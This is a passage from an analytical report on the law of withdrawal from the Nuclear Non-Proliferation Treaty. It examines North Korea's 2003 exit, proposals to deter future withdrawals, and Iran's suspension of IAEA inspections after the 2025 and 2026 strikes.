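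North Korea can also cite the negotiations of June 1993, when the United States, a depositary of the treaty, asked for a commitment to remain a member but knowingly settled for the word "suspend". The United States was therefore in a weak position to claim later that North Korea had revoked its notice. But a joint statement by two governments could not reduce the notice North Korea owed to every other party and to the Security Council.

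The notice period is meant to give other governments time to respond, which counts heavily against allowing a state to pause it. If a state could pause the period on the 91st day and resume it years later, it could permanently keep the option of leaving with one day's notice. North Korea claimed such a one-day exit after a pause of nearly nine years and seven months.

Article X also requires a notice to state the events behind it. The 1993 notice concerned Team Spirit and the demand for special inspections. Most of the events in the 2003 statement happened after that notice, so no government had had three months to consider them. North Korea tried to link the two announcements by arguing that the United States had abandoned the assurances for which it had suspended its withdrawal. That might explain why North Korea resumed its withdrawal, but the 1993 notice still did not include the new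 grounds.

When North Korea promised in 1994 to remain a party to the NPT and accepted fuel oil in return, it also gave other states good reason to think that its 1993 notice of withdrawal was no longer in effect. North Korea would probably answer that its promise depended on the United States keeping its own commitments.

Most observers at the time preferred the later date. ElBaradei said on the day of the announcement that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, according to Acronym's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter, 2003) says the general view was that the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April, but notes that neither the depositaries nor other parties had issued a statement saying so.

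The April date also has a weakness, because it gives North Korea's 2003 statement an effect that the statement expressly rejected. North Korea never offered three months' notice, so a strict lawyer might conclude that the notice was defective and that North Korea never left. Kirgis raises the opposite possibility, that the notice requirement is a promise rather than a condition of withdrawal. A state might then leave at once and owe reparation to anyone harmed by the lack of notice. But few states could prove such harm, so the notice period would have little force. Treating the statement as an ordinary notice that took effect after three months fits the purpose of Article X best.

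The choice of withdrawal date matters mainly for events between 11 January and 10 April. On 12 February the Board found North Korea in further non-compliance by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, and described the safeguards agreement as "binding and in force". Two weeks later, American officials reported that North Korea had restarted its reactor at Yongbyon. Running the reactor without inspectors was a further breach if North Korea was a party until 10 April, but not if it had left on 11 January, because the agreement would already have ended.

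### How other governments have treated North Korea's status

The Security Council did very little in the three months before North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect in April 2003. It referred the Agency's report to experts in February and met on 9 April, the day before the notice period expired. China and Russia had blocked an American proposal for a critical statement, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). The Council's president told reporters only that its members were concerned.

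Governments also disagreed about whether North Korea had left the NPT. In February the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, "noted the withdrawal" in their summit declaration. Japan said on 10 April that it saw no international consensus that North Korea had withdrawn. An IAEA official told Reuters that only the treaty's members could decide that.

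The members had a chance to do so within weeks, at a meeting in Geneva to prepare for the 2005 review conference. Kucia's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* reports that the three depositaries had not agreed on how to handle North Korea's status. The chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, found "diverging views" among the parties and feared that a debate would paralyse the meeting. He announced that he would keep North Korea's nameplate "temporarily, in his custody", and the secretariat held it in the conference room throughout the session. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Report of the Preparatory Committee on its second session* (2003) records that the members took note of this and moved on.

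Later meetings avoided a ruling in much the same way. The parties came closest to a common position in 2010, when the review conference urged North Korea to return to the treaty and to its safeguards agreement. The 2005 joint statement of the six-party talks, which involved both Koreas, the United States, China, Russia and Japan, had also referred to North Korea "returning" to the NPT. The word suggests that these governments regarded North Korea as outside the treaty, but neither text gives a date for its departure or describes the departure as lawful.

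The Security Council's resolutions contain the same ambiguity. The Council adopted Resolution 1718 in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and Resolution 1874 in June 2009, after its second. Neither declares the withdrawal void. Both demand that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal", which suggests that the withdrawal could still be reversed, but they also demand that it return to the NPT, which suggests that it had already left.

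Their binding provisions make the question less important in practice. In both resolutions, the Council decided under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that North Korea must give up its nuclear weapons and act in accordance with "the obligations applicable to parties" to the NPT and the terms of its safeguards agreement. North Korea has these obligations under the Charter even if it is no longer a party to either treaty. The Council used the power that Bunn and Timerbaev had emphasised, but only after a nuclear explosion, and it did not try to stop the withdrawal.

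The IAEA has continued to write as if the NPT still applied to North Korea. Its General Conference was still adopting resolutions on the implementation of the country's NPT safeguards agreement in 2020, according to the IAEA's chronology. If North Korea left the NPT in 2003, however, Article 26 would have ended that agreement. The Agency can rely on the Security Council's resolutions for the substance of its demands, but they do not by themselves revive an agreement that has ended. Its inspectors have not worked in the country since North Korea expelled them in April 2009.

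In September 2026, North Korea's vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's position as a nuclear-weapon state was permanently fixed "both physically and legally", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because the treaty limits that category to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

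Other governments still avoid saying directly whether North Korea is a party to the NPT. In December 2026, when journalists asked China about North Korea's denuclearisation, its embassy in Seoul referred them to the ambassador's recent remarks that the treaty's authority and integrity must be upheld (Kim, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, 2026). Disputes stymied the 2026 NPT review conference (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The better legal view is that North Korea ceased to be a party on 10 April 2003, but no body with authority over the question has said so, and the usual UN count of 191 parties still includes it.

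## Attempts since 2003 to limit withdrawal and its consequences

The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for its 2003 withdrawal until the country tested a nuclear device three years later. Governments and former officials have since proposed ways to make leaving the NPT harder or to increase the consequences of doing so. Most proposals leave Article X as it is and deal with what happens to a state, its nuclear material and its imported equipment once it gives notice.

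### What survives a lawful exit

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to comply with it, but leaving does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty while the state was a party. A state that secretly diverted plutonium as an NPT member therefore remains responsible for the diversion after it leaves. Other parties could demand, as reparation, that it put the plutonium back under safeguards. The NPT gives no court the power to order this, so enforcing the demand would depend on diplomacy or the Security Council.

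Article 70 is much less useful for material that a state declared and used properly. Pierre Goldschmidt (2015), who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the NPT, points out that the model safeguards agreement has no provision for what happens to such material once the agreement lapses. A lawyer could argue that the state obtained its reactors and fuel on a promise of peaceful use, and that this promise is a "legal situation" that continues after withdrawal. The argument is fairly weak, because Article 70 releases the state from further performance of the treaty, which includes continuing to admit inspectors.

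Some older safeguards agreements can still apply after a state withdraws from the NPT, because they do not depend on the treaty. They cover only specified reactors, fuel or equipment, usually because a supplier insisted on it. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT but accept safeguards of this kind at some sites. Where a comprehensive agreement has suspended an older one, as in Iran, the older one can resume after withdrawal.

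Suppliers may also have a contractual right to take back what they sold. US nuclear cooperation agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states generally allow the United States to demand the return of material and equipment if the other country ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. This right would be hard to use, because a reactor that has run for years is too radioactive to ship back and the former customer would have to cooperate.

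These remedies mostly apply to imports. Suppose a state bought a research reactor abroad, then built a centrifuge plant from its own parts and fed it uranium from its own mines. After withdrawal, older safeguards or the supplier's contract might still cover the reactor and any plutonium made in it, but neither would cover the centrifuge plant, which could produce weapons material much faster. Only a new agreement or a binding Security Council decision would keep inspectors at that plant.

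### Penalties agreed in advance

Goldschmidt has proposed the most detailed remedy. Goldschmidt (2020), in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, accepts that nobody can deny states the right to leave, and argues that this makes it more important to dissuade them from using it. He wants the Security Council to adopt a binding "generic" resolution, one that names no country and applies to any state that the IAEA finds in non-compliance. It would do three things:

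- give the IAEA wider inspection powers until it had resolved its doubts about the state;
- deny the state the benefit of improperly acquired material and equipment if it then left the NPT;
- require the state to suspend sensitive fuel-cycle work, such as uranium enrichment.

The timing of the vote matters most in this plan, because the permanent members would vote on a generic resolution before they knew which state it would affect. When North Korea gave notice in 1993, China refused to support steps to restrain it, although the other four permanent members appeared ready to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. If the Council only promised to meet whenever a state gave notice, a permanent member could still protect a friendly state by vetoing any action proposed at the meeting.

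The same feature helps explain why the Council has not adopted one. A permanent member would have to accept in advance that the penalties might apply to its own allies. Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, asks whether the United States would still lead efforts to sanction friendly countries such as South Korea, Japan or Poland if they sought to withdraw, or whether its response would depend on political ties.

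Like Goldschmidt, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025), published in the month of the first strikes on Iran, supported automatic measures. It called for economic and nuclear supply sanctions on any non-nuclear-weapon state that left the NPT before returning to full compliance with its safeguards agreement. Routine inspections would continue until the state was in full compliance. The Security Council would declare such a withdrawal a threat to international peace and security, which would allow it to take binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

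Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes that the failure to deter withdrawal "has certainly not been due to a lack of ideas". The contrast between the responses to Iraq and North Korea supports him. Governments responded to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme by agreeing on the additional protocol. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls it disturbing that no comparable measures followed North Korea's exit.

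### Resolution 1887

The Security Council came closest to a general rule on 24 September 2009, when President Barack Obama chaired a summit meeting that unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. The full text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). Three paragraphs bear on withdrawal:

- In **paragraph 17**, the Council undertakes to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the events that the state cites in it. It also affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
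- In **paragraph 18**, it encourages exporting states to obtain a right to demand their material and equipment back if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement or the IAEA Board finds it in non-compliance. The right would extend to plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer made with the imports.
- In **paragraph 20**, it urges exporters to require that safeguards on those same items continue if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement.

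The Council used the verbs "undertakes", "encourages" and "urges", and used "decides", its usual word for a binding order, only in the closing formula. An exporter that ignores paragraphs 18 and 20 therefore breaks no rule. Even if an exporter follows them, they cover only the goods it supplied, so the home-built centrifuge plant would remain outside safeguards.

In paragraph 17, the Council promised to consider the events cited in a state's withdrawal notice, which gives some support to lawyers who think it may examine the state's reasons. The Council did not promise to rule on whether those events were adequate grounds for withdrawal. The White House said only that the paragraph made clear the Council's intent to address a notice immediately.

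Fifteen governments adopted this resolution, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which are recognised nuclear-weapon states. In their analysis for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, McGrath and Savvidis note that the resolution covers subjects on which the NPT's parties remained sharply divided. The Council acknowledged this division in paragraph 17, which mentions continuing discussions in the NPT review process about how the parties could respond collectively to a withdrawal.

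### The review conferences of 2005 to 2022

NPT parties hold a review conference about every five years and adopt its conclusions by consensus, so a single government can block them. At the 2005 conference, the first after North Korea's exit, the European Union proposed that a state's nuclear facilities and material stay under safeguards after it withdraws. The conference ended without any substantive agreement.

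The 2010 conference produced the most recent agreed outcome, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The parties adopted a 64-point action plan by consensus, but it contains no step on withdrawal. Withdrawal appears only in the review of the treaty's operation, which the conference president issued on his own responsibility. According to the review, many states considered a withdrawing party responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, and states disagreed on how Article X relates to other international law.

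The next two conferences failed for other reasons. The United States blocked the 2015 final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. The parties still discussed withdrawal in 2022. The Vienna Group of Ten, a caucus of mostly Western states that now has eleven members, called those discussions useful and suggested building on them.

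The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) proposed that the parties agree on principles for exercising the right to withdraw. It also proposed that everything nuclear that a state acquired or developed for peaceful purposes while a party should stay in peaceful use and under safeguards. If the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards ended, "fallback" safeguards would replace them. This goes well beyond Resolution 1887, because it would cover a centrifuge plant that the state built itself. But the working paper is not binding, and it does not explain what would give inspectors the legal right to enter a country that had left the treaty and refused to admit them.

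### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, while the conflict with Iran was unresolved. In *War in the Middle East*, Mukhatzhanova (2026) had expected the war to raise concerns about an Iranian withdrawal and renew the debate about how to respond to one. The first draft of the outcome document included two paragraphs on withdrawal, 81 and 82.

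The paragraphs met little visible opposition, and nobody spoke against them at one committee meeting for which the United Nations (2026) published a transcript. Canada asked to keep them, and Japan welcomed their language on responsibility for earlier violations. Japan added that a notice of withdrawal cannot clear a state of having acquired nuclear capabilities illicitly. Cameroon, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, supported both paragraphs as drafted.

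The drafts then became much shorter, going from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*). The conference ended without an agreed document, so the parties adopted nothing on withdrawal. Participants and observers blamed the failure mainly on Iran, and withdrawal seems to have played no part.

Attacks on safeguarded plants divided the conference. The first draft had extensive language on Iran's non-compliance and the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, replaced this language with a single paragraph on non-compliance that included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". He left the paragraph in brackets, the usual sign that delegations had not agreed on it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*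 (2026) notes that the final draft kept only broader language about attacks or threats against peaceful nuclear facilities.

Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks. Its delegate had argued in committee that the NPT rests on an assurance that nobody will attack peaceful nuclear activities, and that the draft risked "rewarding the aggressor and penalizing the victim". No article of the treaty contains such an assurance, although a state could reasonably argue that the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV is worth little without one.

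Viet did not put the document to a decision, so neither government had to block it formally. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked a late attempt to save the section on improving the review process. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### The objection that Article X is a sovereign right

Many non-aligned states have resisted such proposals for two decades. They argue that Article X gives each party a sovereign right to leave, sets out all the conditions for doing so, and can be narrowed only by amending the treaty. Amendment is very hard because Article VIII requires the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA Board. An approved amendment still binds only the states that ratify it. These governments see a Security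 Council resolution or a conference text that adds conditions as an attempt to avoid that procedure.

Supporters reply that the proposals regulate the consequences of withdrawal and leave the right to withdraw unchanged. A state can still leave after giving three months' notice.

This reply is convincing for violations committed before withdrawal, because Article 70 already makes a departing state responsible for them. It also works for export conditions, since a buyer accepts them in its contract and can refuse the deal. It is weaker for safeguards that outlast membership, because Article 26 of the safeguards agreement ends them when the state leaves the NPT, and the state joined on those terms.

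Automatic sanctions are the least consistent with the reply. Goldschmidt says he wants to dissuade states from leaving, and a penalty heavy enough to do that in practice limits the right to withdraw. The Council may still act under the UN Charter against a threat to the peace, but if it found in advance that every withdrawal was such a threat, the finding would cover states whose departure threatened nobody. Goldschmidt and the Breaking Defense article avoid much of this problem by directing their penalties at states in breach of their safeguards agreements.

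### States that leave after an attack

None of the main proposals has a separate rule for a state that withdraws from the NPT because another country attacked it. The proposals would still differ in how they treat such a state, because different events trigger them. The table shows how they would apply to a state with a clean inspection record that withdraws after an air strike on its reactor.

| Measure | Trigger | Result for the attacked state |
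|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1887, paragraph 17 | Any notice of withdrawal | The Council considers the attack that the notice cites |
| Resolution 1887, paragraphs 18 and 20 | End of the safeguards agreement | Suppliers may reclaim imports or keep them under safeguards, if their contracts allow it |
| Vienna Group of Ten | Any withdrawal | All its peaceful nuclear facilities and material stay under safeguards |
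| Goldschmidt's generic resolution | Finding of non-compliance | No penalty |
| Breaking Defense | Withdrawal while in breach of safeguards | No penalty |

Paragraph 17 could even help the attacked state, because it commits the Council to discuss the strike. It would help less if a permanent member had carried out or backed the attack.

The penalties for non-compliance are harder to apply fairly when the attack disrupts inspections. A state that could not account for uranium under a collapsed building might also withhold reports, and the Board could find it in non-compliance for conduct that began with the bombing. The Vienna Group's paper acknowledges that armed conflict can leave a state unable to meet its safeguards obligations in full, but its note on withdrawal does not mention attacks.

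Mukhatzhanova observes that the Board's finding against Iran came so soon before the first Israeli strikes that Iran arguably had little chance to put things right. Under a generic resolution, Iran would still have faced the full penalties if it had then withdrawn.

The parties could write an exception for attacked states into the principles that the Vienna Group wants. The exception would need limits, because a state suspected of a secret weapons programme is more likely than most to be bombed, and a blanket exception would let it leave without penalty. They could waive sanctions for the withdrawal itself but keep the state's existing material under safeguards. The attacked state would probably object that inspectors' findings could help its enemy choose the next targets.

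## Iran's suspension of cooperation with inspectors since June 2025

Iran has not given notice of withdrawal from the NPT, so no penalty for leaving could apply to it. Its dispute with the IAEA is about the reports it must submit and the inspections it must allow as a member of the treaty. Since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of every nuclear facility that Israel or the United States bombed that month, but for a time it let them into most of the others.

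### The strikes and the departure of the inspectors

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the attacks lasted until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The Agency assessed that the attacks had affected seven declared facilities containing nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab that contained none. Thirteen other declared facilities were not damaged.

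The Agency knows least about the last of Iran's 22 declared facilities, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the Agency about the plant on 12 June, the day the Board found the country in non-compliance, and agreed to an immediate inspection. The Agency planned the visit for 13 June but cancelled it when the bombing began.

According to the IAEA's report of 3 September 2025, the Agency stopped all its fieldwork for safety reasons, "to which Iran agreed". By the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Later accounts from both sides leave out this initial agreement to stop inspections.

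On the first day of the strikes, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Agency in a letter that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has since given no account of the material at the bombed sites.

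The Agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. It is most concerned about the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to the roughly 90% used in weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the Agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced uranium enriched to 60%.

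Grossi has warned that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the Agency's 25 kg threshold for one explosive device. The Agency aims to check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not been able to do so for 17 months.

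### The law of 2 July 2025

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the Agency, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July. Under the law, the suspension lasts until the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, determines that certain conditions have been met, including assured protection for Iran's nuclear facilities. The Agency could not meet that condition itself, because it has no means of preventing an attack.

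The law still allowed inspectors to make individual visits approved by the Supreme National Security Council. The day after the signing, Araghchi said that Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement, and that cooperation would now go through the Council. Iran was thus suspending cooperation while still accepting the treaty as binding.

Grossi rejected this distinction, saying that a decision under domestic law did not alter Iran's NPT obligations (UN News, 2025). That November he added that a country cannot say it remains in the NPT and then not comply with its obligations (quoted in All Israel News).

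### Iran's draft and the Cairo agreement

Over the summer of 2025 Iran sought new procedures, while the Agency wanted to resume inspections under the existing safeguards agreement. On 23 July Iran agreed to receive a technical team to discuss "temporary practical arrangements". When the team reached Tehran on 11 August, Iranian officials said "separate arrangements" were needed. The Agency answered that any new arrangement had to operate within the safeguards agreement.

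Three days later Iran sent a detailed draft. At undamaged facilities, the Agency would have to request inspections case by case. For damaged facilities, Iran would submit a report within a month of the arrangement's completion, and the two sides would then negotiate how to cooperate. The Agency noted that the draft also included matters beyond its verification responsibilities.

Under the safeguards agreement, the Agency notifies Iran of a routine inspection and Iran must admit the inspectors. The draft would have required the Agency to get permission first. It would also have made special reports on lost or exposed material, which the agreement requires "without delay", due only after a successful negotiation.

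Iran also withdrew its approval of two experienced inspectors on 14 August. After a visit to Fordow in May, they had taken some pages of a design document to Vienna instead of leaving them at the plant. The Agency called this an oversight, expressed regret and returned the pages on 26 May. Iran considered the inspectors' action a breach of the safeguards agreement. The Agency replied that the inspectors had not breached confidentiality and that Iran's withdrawal of their approval was unjustified.

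Grossi answered the draft on 15 August. He wrote that implementation of the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances, and asked for special reports on the enriched uranium at the damaged sites and for updated design information. He also offered to adapt inspection methods to Iran's security concerns, as long as both sides' rights and obligations stayed the same. Talks in Vienna on 22 August produced no agreement, but inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant on 27 August.

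On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on "practical steps" for resuming safeguards. According to the IAEA's report of 12 November 2025, it provided that:

- the Agency would continue to give advance notice of inspections at undamaged facilities;
- Iran would report on the damaged facilities and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time";
- technical experts would review the inspection methods for each facility, while rights and obligations under the safeguards agreement remained unaltered.

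Iran therefore gave up the case-by-case requests in its draft. In return, the Agency accepted a looser timetable for the report on damaged sites than the one month Iran had proposed. Grossi described the text as a way to reconcile Iran's new law with its existing legal obligations, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. The same week, he called the safeguards agreement "the sole legally binding treaty" on the subject, so he evidently did not see the Cairo agreement as replacing it.

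The Cairo agreement only partly worked. On 10 and 11 September the Agency gave notice of inspections at undamaged facilities, covering four facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections in Isfahan. Iran at first admitted inspectors only to the Tehran Research Reactor, then opened the other three Tehran facilities after the Agency complained in October. On 11 November Iran wrote that it had allowed 11 inspections since late August, but that all cooperation depended on a decision by the Supreme National Security Council. In practice, the Agency still needed permission, which the agreement had seemed to make unnecessary.

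In September 2025, the Security Council resolutions on Iran from 2006 to 2010 came back into effect through "snapback", a procedure for restoring measures that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted. Iran rejects the procedure as "null and void", and Russia and China also deny that the resolutions apply. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void but did not formally notify the Agency at that stage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

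On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report quarterly on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges, and on its compliance with the restored resolutions. Iran told him the same day that the Cairo agreement was terminated. Araghchi said the Board's resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation". Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, argued that day that the Agency's own reporting showed that the situation resulted from the attacks (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

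Iran took some steps to implement the Cairo agreement. It never produced the report on damaged sites, but the Agency wrote on 12 November that Iran had begun to facilitate access to undamaged ones, and Grossi told the Board that this was "welcome", according to *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, a report by the Iranian news agency IMNA. The Arms Control Association's statement that, by the Agency's account, Iran had taken no steps is therefore too strong.

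### Inspections after the Cairo agreement ended

Inspections of undamaged sites continued after Iran terminated the agreement. Between mid-November 2025 and late January 2026, Iran opened four undamaged facilities at Isfahan to inspectors. In mid-February they visited a waste store at Karaj and a small site in Tehran. The IAEA reported that by 27 February Iran had given access at least once to every undamaged facility except the Karun power plant, which was in the early stages of construction and contained no nuclear material.

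Iran still provided neither reports on the bombed facilities nor access to them. On 29 January the Agency warned that without these it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material. Iran replied on 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its "essential security considerations". It wrote that removing the threats against it would create the conditions for further cooperation.

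Grossi replied the next day that cooperation under the safeguards agreement could not depend on eliminating "perceived threats". He also noted that Iran had never responded to the Agency's offer to discuss how to report on the damaged facilities and gain access to them.

The Agency then asked to inspect the new Isfahan enrichment plant and a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels. Iran answered that both sites had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

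The traffic suggests that at least the entrance was accessible, but it does not prove that Iran moved the uranium, and the Agency could not determine the purpose of activity it saw at other bombed sites. On 18 February the Agency offered to examine the new plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so this step would not require a visit to the plant. Danger at the site could hardly explain a refusal to meet there. In June the Agency still did not know where the plant was.

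### The 2026 war and the inspections promised in June

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Agency stopped its verification work for a second time.

The new strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026). They also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Iran counted at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between June 2025 and early April 2026. It gave this figure in *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution*,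 an informal paper against a resolution the Board was about to consider.

Inspectors nevertheless returned to Bushehr on 1 June, about five weeks after Iran last notified the Agency of an attack on the site. So Iran could arrange an inspection at a recently attacked site, although the reactor itself was intact and held Russian-supplied fuel of little use for weapons.

On 10 June the IAEA's Board adopted the resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution stresses that Iran's agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended". The Board demanded complete information on Iran's nuclear material and facilities, and all the access needed to check it. It also said it was ready to decide the timing of a report to the Security Council.

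A week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in Islamabad. Its 14 points set out broad principles for ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said on 24 June that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the details. Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026) reports that he cited the memorandum to rebut Tehran's claim that bombed enrichment sites were off limits. Iran maintained that any access depended on a final agreement, according to La Nación's *Grossi se pone firme y asegura que habrá inspecciones nucleares en Irán* (2026).

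Grossi's appeal to the memorandum was practical, but it fitted awkwardly with the Agency's legal position that Iran's duty to admit inspectors is unconditional. An unconditional duty does not need confirmation in a deal with Washington. The deal soon failed, with fighting resuming about three weeks after the signing, and Iran blamed the United States. The promised inspections of bombed sites did not take place, and inspectors visited no facilities in the following reporting period, not even Bushehr.

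The Agency's reports and statements to the Board give the following record of access:

| Period | Where inspectors worked |
|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nowhere |
| Late August to mid-November 2025 | Bushehr and undamaged facilities in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Undamaged facilities, including those in Isfahan and Karaj |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | Nowhere |
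| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| Early June to 1 September 2026 | Nowhere |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr |

After June 2025, Iran was slowly reopening its undamaged sites to inspectors until the second war began. Bushehr is the only facility the Agency had inspected between the start of that war and November 2026, when the Associated Press incorrectly reported that this had been the case since June 2025.

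### The report to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to make the report to the Security Council that it had put off at five meetings. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In a statement published by the UK government, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said Iran had responded to the June resolution by preventing all fieldwork, and that more time was unlikely to change its course.

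In June 2025 the Board based the formal finding behind the report on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. The finding does not concern the bombed sites, and the violation came before the attacks, though Iran's conduct after them explains why the Board lost patience.

Najafi told the Board that a finding of non-compliance requires credible evidence of a breach and that the Agency had never verified any diversion of nuclear material. His argument does not fully address the finding, which was about undeclared material and poor cooperation rather than proven diversion.

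Iran kept Bushehr open to inspectors after the vote, and they worked there from 12 to 15 September. On 24 September Pezeshkian told Fox News that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification", but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Araghchi and the US envoy Steve Witkoff had held indirect talks in New York three days earlier without a breakthrough.

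The Security Council discussed the report on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran to provide information and access "without any further delay" and called this its legal obligation. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

In its next report, on 13 November, the Agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex there, but that a senior diplomat said its location and condition remained unknown. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Agency also encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting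 inspectors back in. This was a more modest request than the full and immediate access the Board had demanded in June.

The Board met again on 19 November. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was "no current technical reason" why inspectors could not enter the bombed sites. Najafi answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). By then, inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

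### How each side explains its position

Iran argues that the safeguards rules assume peacetime conditions. It wrote in its June 2026 paper that there are no "established, standardized, or predefined safeguards procedures" for facilities attacked on this scale. It therefore wants to agree on procedures with the Agency before inspections resume at the bombed sites. It also wants safe access to the sites and a permanent end to attacks and threats first. The timing of inspections would then depend largely on the United States and Israel, and neither Iran nor the Agency could end the delay.

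Najafi (2026) put Iran's case most fully on 9 September in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, a speech to the Board that Iran's foreign ministry published. He said that Iran "has neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" and was "simply unable to perform them". He relied on the Vienna Convention's rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances, though whether they excuse Iran in law is a separate question.

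His account is not entirely consistent. Earlier in the same speech he accused other governments of disregarding legal principles that allow suspension, and Iran's law of July 2025 suspends cooperation. Iran therefore seems to claim a right to suspend safeguards while denying that it has used that right. The denial may be deliberate, because a state that has merely been prevented from performing its duties has not openly challenged the agreement.

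Iran also emphasises that the Agency stopped work first. Najafi said the Agency did so "unilaterally", which conflicts with its September 2025 account that Iran agreed. The argument has also weakened because the Agency has repeatedly offered to return. But Iran can fairly say that events supported its warnings. After June 2025 it insisted that further attacks were likely, which some Western governments treated as a pretext, and the United States and Israel attacked again eight months later.

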